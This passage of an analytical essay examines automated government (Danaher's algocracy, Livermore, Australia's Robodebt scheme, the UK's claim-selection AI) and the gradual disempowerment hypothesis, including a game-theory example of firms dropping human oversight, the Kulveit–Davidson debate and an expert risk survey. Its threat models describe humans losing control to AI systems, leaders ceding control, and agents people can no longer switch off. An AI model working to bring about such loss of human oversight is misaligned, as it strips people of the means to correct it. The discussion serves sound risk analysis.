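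The version that mentioned only benefits is more informative because nothing in it suggested a loss of control, but its effect was small, at 0.36 points. For welfare alone, the rise was 0.23 points, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.46, so it could be due to chance, although Wuttke and colleagues call the effect robust in all three areas.

The experiment also had no version in which a human office was unreachable, gave no reasons and could not be replaced, so its results cannot separate objections to AI from objections to unaccountable government of any kind.

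### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Philosophers call a government's right to rule legitimacy. Whether people trust a government doesn't determine whether it has this right. Public decisions need legitimacy because the state enforces them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics often call automated decisions illegitimate without drawing on what political philosophers have written about legitimacy.

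The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, does draw on it. By algocracy he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. It doesn't require machines to seize power, and Danaher thinks it has real advantages. His argument against it is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
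2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. Therefore, growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

In Danaher's view, legitimacy depends on both the procedure and its results, so a loss of understanding has to be weighed against better results. Someone who judged procedures only by their results would reject the first premise. Danaher answers that a court could then justify treating witnesses cruelly if this made its verdicts more accurate. He also rejects the view that only the procedure matters, because a respectful procedure could reliably lead to terrible decisions.

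Danaher thinks the first premise requires that citizens be able to examine and criticise the factors an automated system uses, though they need not follow every detail. Knowing that a tax authority's program looks for likely tax evaders, for example, isn't enough. This resembles Slater's requirement that the public's authorisation of an AI legislature be informed, but Danaher applies it to everyday administration as well as to lawmaking.

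For the second premise, Danaher gives three reasons why governments will find it hard to keep their systems understandable. Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and agencies keep theirs secret so that people can't cheat them. Programs that learn their rules from data often can't supply a reason for a result. And agencies build new programs on top of old ones, until hardly anybody understands how they work together. He compares this to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is room. The warehouse is more efficient, and everyone knows why, but no worker can find anything without the software.

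Danaher does not want governments to dismantle these systems. Tax authorities are short of staff, and a program might catch evaders whom officials would miss. It might also be less biased than an official, if its designers took care. He considers giving every citizen an algorithm to explain the government's. That seems more feasible now that a claimant can ask a chatbot to explain a refusal letter. But the claimant would then be deferring to the chatbot, which can't explain criteria that the office keeps secret.

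### Human offices are opaque too

One reply is that few people ever understood how benefits officers made their decisions. An officer may refuse a claim because she is tired or dislikes the claimant's accent, yet sincerely believe that she was applying the income rule. Ordinary citizens also can't follow the expert advice behind most policies. If a decision is legitimate only when people understand how it was made, many decisions made entirely by people are not legitimate.

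Danaher answers that relying on experts is a compromise that we should probably overcome if we could, and that algorithms may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This is a large concession, because if legitimacy comes in degrees and existing offices fall well short of the ideal, a government has to compare each program with the office it would replace, and the program will sometimes be better. An auditor can test a program in a way that isn't possible with an officer, by submitting a thousand invented applications, then changing only the applicants' ages to see which decisions change.

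*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects to a different step, arguing that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. This might help defend Landru, the machine that makes all policy in Slater's example. It does much less to defend a benefits office, because the office still has its duties and breaches them if its software leaves it unable to explain a refusal.

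Officials also differ from programs in that they argue with their superiors and delay orders they think are wrong, as the law professor Michael Livermore points out in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). Livermore thinks democracies depend on this resistance, although principal-agent theory normally treats it as a defect because a good agent does what the principal wants. A government whose agents all obeyed instantly would be much more powerful, and fewer people would control it. Having isolated workers click "approve" wouldn't help, because the safeguard depends on people inside the institution being able to push back and regularly doing so.

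Livermore's example is Albania, whose government announced in 2025 that an AI system would choose the winners of all its supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks this may be defensible because corruption is such a problem there. But officials who can award contracts can also respond to local communities and build alliances against the ruling coalition, and a program designed to stop favouritism might also stop them from doing so.

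Livermore's argument is more useful than Danaher's for distinguishing people from programs, because it applies even to a program that everybody understands. Its weakness is that officials can obstruct good policies as easily as bad ones, and often don't resist when they should.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's government automated the recovery of welfare debts in a scheme known as Robodebt. It began pilots in 2015 and stopped raising debts by the disputed method in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later investigated it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces much of the commission's overview.

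For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked about 20,000 files in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from just three financial years. The measure was the main part of a budget package that the government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, and the savings depended on removing officers from the process. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If she didn't respond, or couldn't supply details that the department accepted, the system worked out her income by averaging:

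assumed income per fortnight = income reported by the employer ÷ number of fortnights in the period.

She got the same result if she confirmed that the reported total was right, and nobody warned her of this. But under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had no work.

Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. If her employer reports that she worked the whole year, the system divides her total of 13,000 dollars by 26 and treats her as earning 500 dollars every fortnight.

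Now suppose she claimed benefit only in the 13 fortnights without work, and truthfully declared that she had no income. Under a simplified benefit of 550 dollars a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, she was entitled to the full 550. The system assigns her an income of 500 dollars for each of those fortnights, which would reduce her benefit by 200 to 350, and calculates that the government overpaid her by 200 dollars 13 times. Although she owes nothing, it bills her for 2,600 dollars and, as Robodebt did, adds a 10% penalty, bringing the total to 2,860 dollars.

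Income averaging gives the right figure for every fortnight only if a person's pay never changes. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that constant pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The department was therefore applying the formula to the people for whom it was least likely to be accurate.

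By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Many had probably never seen the first letter, since the department used old addresses and only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact. Officials had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. The scheme asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum.

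### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Parliament would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively to make averaging lawful, and the Commission was certain that this would have met opposition. By avoiding that debate, the officials in practice replaced Parliament's rule with one of their own, which Australians had no part in making.

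By the start of 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was lawful. The department in charge of welfare policy assured him that it was, and he then decided not to raise the question in his April 2017 report. Ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

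Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, because an average can't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected their debts, did not appeal, and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could hardly learn from them. In August 2018, a law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the advice finalised. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case.

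The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised against it and while it was settling a second court case. It eventually cancelled 1.751 billion dollars of debts and repaid 746 million to about 381,000 people. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four-fifths of the 1.15 million reviews were in phases that began in 2017 or later, when the scheme's faults were already public.

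### What carries over to AI

Robodebt was an automated system but not AI, since its central step was simple division. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out that such systems are older than AI and include those that calculate a payment from a formula. Robodebt's averaging error is therefore not evidence that AI would be inaccurate. A system that could read payslips and ask a student when she had stopped work might well have avoided the error.

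The case shows that a program can be simple and still be opaque to the people it affects. Recipients couldn't understand their debts because the department didn't explain them. But because the formula was simple, lawyers who examined it could say exactly what was wrong with it. If the department had used a model that weighed hundreds of factors, the same lawyers might have argued for years about whether it was wrong at all. Danaher's worry about systems that nobody can understand is strongest when somebody tries to prove an error.

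Winning an appeal also doesn't help anyone else if the rule survives, as happened when people successfully contested their own debts at the tribunal. In South Africa, a think tank and a campaign group challenged the whole system that vets applicants for a social grant, and the High Court found it unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

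Dependence on automation explains little of what went wrong in Australia. The department could have gone back to checking fewer files by hand, and it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff anyway because the online system worked so badly. The scheme lasted because ministers and senior officials defended it.

Robodebt both supports Livermore's view of officials and counts against it. Compliance officers who phoned people would often have found that a student had worked for only part of the year, but the scheme was designed to do without those calls. Yet many of the officials who remained did not resist. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, Holmes found it remarkable how far public servants had been prepared to go to oblige ministers who wanted savings. Keeping people in an institution makes resistance possible, but they also need some protection when they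 object.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Danaher would worry that this hands power to experts. In Australia, though, an outside expert helped people who could not have made the legal argument themselves. The law professor Terry Carney published a criticism of averaging, a tribunal member relied on it in a ruling, and the ruling led the department in charge of welfare policy to seek the law firm's advice.

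### Choosing whom to investigate

In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing AI at an earlier stage of the process. Its model picks which claims staff should review under Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says staff will make all decisions, but there are concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants.

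If the department keeps to this, the arrangement will be closer to what Australia did before Robodebt than to Robodebt itself, because a person will check a suspicious claim before the department issues a debt. The model still effectively decides who has to go through a review, which can be stressful even for someone who has done nothing wrong.

Staff can't correct a biased selection by judging each case well. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims contain an error. If a model picks 400 claims from one group and 100 from the other, and is no better than chance at finding errors within each group, careful staff will find about 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. Even if all their decisions are right, the first group will seem to make four times as many errors. If the department trains its next model on these totals, that model might pick even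 more claims from the first group. Reviewing some claims at random would show that the two groups make errors equally often.

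## How losses in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce each other

People can often correct one failing institution by using another. Robodebt recipients went to court, newspapers reported their cases, and the government eventually gave in. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that AI could weaken people's influence over all the major institutions at the same time, so they could no longer use one to correct another.

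*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the hypothesis. In this account, people lose influence because firms, governments and individuals keep finding that a machine does the next job better or more cheaply than a person. This can happen without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in capabilities, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

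### Six premises

Kulveit and colleagues use the word alignment for institutions as well as for AI systems. An economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, whether or not it is fair. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
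3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The institutions affect one another, so losing influence over one can cause losses in the rest.
6. If the losses go far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

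Most of the argument rests on the second premise, which is about leverage. Workers who strike use their leverage deliberately. But a woman who buys a coffee on her way to work also has some influence over what cafés sell, and she has it only because somebody needs her work enough to pay her. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this unintended influence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

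History supports the premise only in part. Slave plantations depended entirely on human labour and treated the labourers atrociously, so being needed doesn't protect people who can't withhold their work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions which relied on people have done terrible things, but argue that these institutions still had to keep enough people alive and cooperating to avoid collapse. On this reading, the need for human labour limits how badly a society can treat people in general, which is a weaker claim than saying it makes institutions serve them.

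Pensioners are harder for the hypothesis to explain. Most of them do no paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the groups politicians are most afraid to offend, because they vote. This suggests that formal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that human officials count the votes. Neither side can cite a precedent for how a society treats a whole population it has no use for.

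### Two firms and a table

Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI more authority, perhaps so far that they cannot compete. They do not quantify this prediction.

Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, use AI to settle claims and pay people to check its decisions. Each makes £10 million a year. Checking costs each of them £2 million. It also slows them down, so a firm that stopped checking while its rival carried on would win over business worth £3 million. But unchecked software makes expensive mistakes. Fraudsters learn to exploit it, and scandals put people off buying insurance from anyone. Suppose that each firm that stops checking costs both firms £3 million in this way. Their yearly profits, in millions of pounds, are then:

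| | Birch keeps checking | Birch stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps checking** | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 4, Birch 12 |
| **Alder stops checking** | Alder 12, Birch 4 | Alder 6, Birch 6 |

If Birch keeps checking, Alder makes £12 million by stopping and £10 million by continuing. If Birch stops, Alder makes £6 million by stopping and £4 million by continuing. Alder is £2 million better off without human checkers whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. So both stop, and each makes £6 million when it could have made £10 million if both had continued. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

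The trap exists because a firm that stops checking gains £5 million (2 in savings and 3 in new business), suffers £3 million of the damage itself, and ignores the damage to its rival. Fairly small changes would remove it:

- If customers did not move to the faster firm, stopping would gain a firm £2 million and cost it £3 million.
- If the law made each firm compensate the other for the damage, a firm that stopped alone would make 9, which is less than 10.
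- If the firms could watch each other, each could threaten to stop for good as soon as the other did. Cheating would then bring in an extra £2 million once and lose £4 million in every later year. It would pay only for a firm that valued next year's profit at less than a third of this year's.

The threat is much less credible among fifty insurers than between two. It also fails if Alder can't tell whether Birch's checkers read the files or just click "accept", and this kind of oversight is easy to fake. Countries that compete over military AI may be in the worst position, because no court has the authority to order them to pay compensation.

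The trap would also disappear if the software made so few mistakes that each firm's decision to stop using human checkers cost both firms only £0.5 million each. With no checkers, they would make £11 million each. Neither would regret stopping, and people would lose the deciding role even sooner. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires only that removing people is profitable, not that firms face a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma explains why it might go ahead even when the firms would prefer that it didn't.

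Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures to replace workers with AI. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which have equivalents for AI. When people expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it. Employers then have fewer skilled people to hire and a stronger reason to use AI.

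### The economy

Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as evidence that today's economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and unless they get money some other way, what they want no longer determines what firms produce. Strikes and boycotts lose force for the same reason, since an unpopular industry could use AI in place of people who object to working there.

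Wages might not give an early warning. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for some time as AI takes over tasks, then collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can read both rising and falling wages as consistent with it. The evidence so far, mostly weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, fits many possible futures.

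### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas, habits and stories compete to be passed on. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who use them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have depended on people to survive and spread. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do.

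AI might become able to create, choose and pass on ideas without people. Ideas could then spread because AI systems can easily reproduce them. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Users later found that a few lines of prompting could make an unrelated model, Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney.

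Sydney is weak evidence for the larger claim. It did little harm, as Kulveit and colleagues say, and it spread because people found it fascinating. AI companies have since noticed the pattern and now usually adjust their products to prevent it. But the example does show that a pattern can begin in one company's model and reappear in another's without anybody planning it.

Culture is the hardest of the three systems to analyse because it shapes what people want. If AI-made entertainment persuaded a generation that voting was pointless, their institutions might give them what they wanted while they lost their influence. This would not be a failure of alignment if alignment means giving people what they want. One could still use the theories of individual autonomy that Christman and Oshana defend to ask whether those wants were really the people's own.

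### The state

States have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues think this need pushed rulers to share power and provide services. Governments had to educate workers to make them productive and offer soldiers something in return for fighting willingly.

The closest real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Governments that don't depend on taxing their people can more easily ignore them, and can use the money to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, every state might come to resemble these. However, Norway's example suggests that such neglect isn't inevitable. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and today's democracies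 would likewise have theirs before AI supplied the revenue.

Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives, which gives people a different kind of leverage. Automated forces would remove that leverage, and automated surveillance could help the state stop protests before they form. This may be the strongest part of the argument about the state, because automation would take away the last resort of people who have already lost their economic and legal influence. It also fits Livermore's point that democracies rely on officials who sometimes resist, though Robodebt showed that officials often don't.

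Third, if AI drafts and interprets legislation, the law may become too complicated for anyone to use without an AI system. Citizens would still formally have their rights but would depend on AI to find out what they were.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

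Suppose people receive all of an economy's income of 100. AI then raises total income to 1,000, of which people receive 200, while the other 800 pays for the activities of AI systems that nobody directs. People are twice as rich but control only a fifth of spending, so their disempowerment is relative. Now suppose that the AI systems' demand for land and energy makes food and heating four times as expensive. People's income of 200 buys only half as much food and heating as 100 did before, so their disempowerment has started to become absolute, even though goods such as entertainment may still be cheap and plentiful.

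Kulveit and colleagues compare a relative loss of human influence over culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and their cultures are flourishing in some ways, but these cultures have little influence over the countries around them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if living standards do not fall, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about welfare could deny that it is bad in itself, but would still have to explain what would stop it from becoming absolute once people have lost the power to prevent that.

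### How losses could spread

Each of the three systems can protect people when another fails, as when a state regulates a harmful industry. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which one institution influences another work equally well for harmful purposes. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company that profits from replacing workers could likewise lobby against rules that protect them and pay for campaigns that make the change seem natural. If this succeeded, the company would earn more and could spend more on further lobbying and campaigns.

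Attempts to repair a loss in one area can also cause a loss in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy what they need again, but they now depend on the state they once supported with their taxes. The state gains leverage over its citizens just as it needs them less. The welfare recipients affected by Australia's Robodebt scheme already depended on the state for income, and the government billed hundreds of thousands of them for money they did not owe. Giving voters more direct control over the state has a similar weakness, because it makes the state more exposed to whoever shapes voters' opinions.

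None of this establishes that the losses would run out of control. Suppose AI directly costs people 10% of their influence over the economy and 10% of their influence over the state, and that each point lost in one takes a further *k* points from the other. The losses settle at

loss in each = 10% ÷ (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.2, people lose 12.5% of their influence over each, which is only slightly more than the direct loss. If *k* is 0.5, they lose 20%, and if it is 0.9, they lose everything. *k* could also be negative. For example, voters alarmed by job losses might demand more from the government and get it. At −0.5, the losses would shrink to about 6.7%. Influence doesn't really come in percentages, and nobody has measured anything like *k*. So it is plausible that the losses reinforce each other, as the fifth premise claims, but the conclusion depends on how strongly they do.

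Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, makes a similar objection, asking why the three systems would not reinforce one another in staying good, since they start out fairly good. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that the most worrying link is cultural, because people might come to believe that handing power to AI as fast as possible is good. Davidson accepts that this belief could spread even while people were still rich, but he thinks ordinary competition would drive it. He sees the real danger as pressure to hand power to untrustworthy AI systems, and thinks the interplay of economy, culture and state adds little to that danger.

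### If people still own capital

Davidson's main economic objection is that people can have money without earning wages. They can own shares in the companies that run the AI, use AI systems that invest as well as any other investor could, and vote for governments that tax AI profits. If people own the machines, the 800 in the earlier example belongs to them.

Jan Kulveit answers that owning capital is less secure than it sounds. An investor has to hold the right assets during an upheaval that nobody can predict. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocrats, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on the state enforcing it. Income can belong to someone in name only. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes on behalf of a king who has almost no say in how much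 it collects or where the money goes.

Davidson points out that property already depends completely on the state, so it is hard to see how that dependence could grow. The best answer is that wages provide a second source of income. Workers who lose their savings can rebuild them from wages, while a pensioner without a pension may go hungry. If everybody lived on capital, a single change in the law could do far more damage than it could today.

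This objection weakens the third premise. Humans as a whole could keep their economic influence even if machines do the work, because some humans may own the machines. But most people own much less capital than they would need to live on, so what Davidson describes would protect humanity's share of income better than the warehouse worker's. Whether broader ownership could solve this is a separate question.

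### A few people or nobody

Davidson also concludes that if AI systems obey their owners, the heads of governments and AI companies will keep their power and may gain a lot more. He finds it hard to see how they could lose it unless the systems were misaligned. If the systems do obey, the likely outcome is that a few people hold power rather than that everyone loses it.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands who is in charge of large organisations. A state's AI systems would serve the state, and its president is often more the state's servant than its master. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that. If the systems served the institution, the humans at the top could end up approving whatever it produced, as the British king does when he signs laws.

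Another critic disputes the example of kings, noting that monarchs were aware they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was guillotined, after which other kings judged it safer to give way. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than like gradual disempowerment. It is also unclear why a leader who saw her AI systems becoming loyal to the institution would not change their instructions.

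One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that leaders might see the loss of human control coming and go along anyway. A leader could accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system do as it pleases afterwards, and rivals would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. To stop the race together, leaders would also have to agree on how to share the benefits of stopping, and there is no obviously fair way to do that.

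Davidson's argument is the stronger one for the next few decades, because people at the top have strong reasons to keep control and the best means of doing so. For everyone else, the difference between the two outcomes is smaller than it looks. A citizen whose work, taxes and consent no longer matter has lost her share of collective autonomy whether power ends up with forty executives or with no human at all. She might have a little more hope under the executives, since people can be shamed, persuaded or replaced.

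### Handing over to well-aligned AI

Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when politicians rely on AI to advise on, draft and interpret laws. Davidson doesn't see why this is bad if the AI is well aligned, because systems more competent and better motivated than politicians would govern better, and refusing to use them would do harm.

Much of the disagreement comes from what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. He agrees that it would not happen with AI that faithfully carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson would worry much less even about the first kind of AI, and considers AI that seeks power for itself a bigger danger. He concedes that society should perhaps demand a higher standard of alignment before handing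 over control.

The insurer example shows why the lower standard may not be enough. Alder's and Birch's software can each do exactly what its owner wants, and both firms still end up with the worse outcome in the table. Making each AI system obey its owner therefore doesn't determine what a society of such owners and systems will do.

If the AI met the higher standard, Davidson's case would be strong as far as welfare goes. But Slater, like Lovett and Zuehl, objects even to perfectly just rule by machine, because people would no longer make their own laws. That would be a real loss of collective autonomy, though a person whose current government is corrupt or cruel might reasonably accept it.

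Davidson expects that as long as people have money, AI-made culture will have to please them, so ideas that hurt them will lose out. Kulveit replies that money doesn't protect anyone's mind, since people with very little of it, running anonymous accounts from other continents, already influence what some extremely rich Americans believe. A more hopeful critic suggests that AI could make wit easy to produce. The French court tolerated Voltaire's attacks because he was wittier than its defenders. With AI, groups that favour human control might produce arguments about as entertaining as their opponents' even with a hundredth of the resources, and people could then choose between them on the merits.

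### Whether there is time to respond

Davidson also thinks people have a strong incentive to keep power, and that they would see trouble coming and adjust. A slow process gives them more chances to do so than a sudden one. Kulveit and colleagues doubt people would use those chances. Economic growth would make the early stages feel like success, and any country that held back might end up with a weaker economy than the countries whose people had given up the most power. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, but they believe intervention is still possible.

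Even if AI keeps improving quickly, its effects may arrive slowly, because firms and governments may have to retrain staff, rewrite rules and reorganise their work before they can hand over many decisions to it.

If so, the premise about competition needs qualifying. A cautious firm won't immediately lose out to rivals that reorganise slowly, so Alder may be able to keep its checkers for years. People may also be slower to hand over many of the decisions that matter most for autonomy, such as what a pension system is for, because nobody can check the answers. Slow change doesn't refute the argument, though, since Kulveit and colleagues described a gradual process. It helps only if institutions use the extra time to act, and people may find a loss that takes thirty years easier to overlook than one that takes three.

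These objections weaken some premises more than others. It remains very plausible that people's leverage protects them, that AI will reduce this leverage for most people, and that AI will pursue harmful incentives more effectively where they already exist. The inference from these premises to a permanent loss of influence by all humans is much weaker. It requires that the feedback between institutions is strong, that the few people who still have power lose it too, and that nobody reverses course in the meantime. Predicting a world in which most people have little influence and a few have a great deal requires fewer assumptions.

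### A peaceful decline

Some people would not call even the final stage a catastrophe. Suppose people in a rich, automated world have fewer children, live long and pleasant lives, and after several centuries leave the planet to AI systems that remember them fondly. Nobody has been killed or robbed, and one can see this as humanity passing the world on to its successors, as parents do.

This view disputes the value that Kulveit and colleagues place on human influence, but not their predictions. Its appeal depends first on whether the successors have experiences, because the comparison with parents fails if nobody is there to enjoy the future. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it, a "Disneyland with no children".

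Whether humanity's decline would count as peaceful also depends on whether people chose it. Couples did not choose it if they want two children but have none because AI companies outbid them for housing. A population that has lost interest in having a future because its entertainment is so absorbing is a harder case, like the employee who decides she never wanted the promotion she couldn't get. A peaceful ending is also only one possibility, and people who have given up their leverage can't make sure they get it.

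### What 272 specialists expect

Researchers cannot test this by experiment, so they have asked specialists. The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously and may revise their answers after each round. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no further measures specifically against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. Participants rated only risks on which they claimed expertise, and 127 rated loss of human agency and autonomy.

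| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | 3.44 or lower | over 5% | 5–10% |

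When participants picked their three greatest concerns, loss of agency was also not among the five most common choices. The top two were weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and power centralisation (24%).

The comparison is slightly unfair to the hypothesis, because the survey splits gradual disempowerment across several categories, with separate ones for competition between developers and states, unemployment, and the concentration of power. On its face, the higher rating for power centralisation fits Davidson's expectation better than Kulveit's. The sharp fall in the rating for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, suggests that participants thought races like the insurers' could be restrained. But partly different groups of people rated each risk, so small differences between the ratings mean little.

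Participants also had different harms in mind when they rated loss of agency, so an average of their ratings doesn't measure belief in any one scenario. One gave catastrophe a 10% chance, or 5% with practical measures, and mentioned gradual disempowerment by name. Another was thinking of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. A third expected people to become so dependent on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not switch the agents off to find out what had gone wrong.

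Saeri and colleagues say that these percentages summarise what the panel believed. When a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of such days, but we have no set of similar five-year periods for checking a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues add that small changes to the wording of the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The scale also puts a worldwide collapse of democracy on the same level as a financial loss of just over $100 billion.

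The panel may have been too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would be a mistake.

The participants' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that some risks stay high even with practical measures because they stem from competition and the replacement of human labour, which safeguards built into AI models may be unable to fix. One participant chose loss of agency as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it until 2030, when it might be too late to prevent the worst outcomes. Someone with that view could, without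 contradiction, give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030 and still think the next five years decisive.

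## Whether people feel powerless, and whether that is helplessness

People could reverse gradual disempowerment in its early stages if enough of them tried, but they have little reason to try if they think it would make no difference. Perceived control, or how much influence people believe they have, therefore matters even when the belief is wrong. For example, a claimant who doesn't appeal because they wrongly assume nobody wins gets no benefit from the right to appeal.

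Many people say they have little control over AI. That alone doesn't make them helpless, because helplessness also involves giving up. Psychologists have studied giving up since the 1960s, at first in dogs, and their experiments show fairly precisely which signs of helplessness to look for.

### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone. They later put the dogs in a box where jumping over a low barrier would end the shock. Most of the dogs never learned to do this, though dogs that had not been through the earlier shocks learned it easily. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the research that followed, much of it by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, students in the same laboratory.

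Seligman and Maier suspected that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. In 1967 they tested this with three groups. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and received the same shocks, which stopped when its partner pressed the panel. The third group received no shocks. When the researchers moved the dogs to the box with the barrier, the second group failed to learn to escape, while the first group learned as well as the third. The shocks alone could not explain this difference, since the first two groups had received the same ones.

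In another experiment, dogs that first received shocks they could stop did not become passive after later shocks they couldn't stop. Seligman and Maier called this immunization.

Control has an exact meaning in this research. It depends on two probabilities:

control = chance of the outcome if one acts − chance of the outcome if one doesn't.

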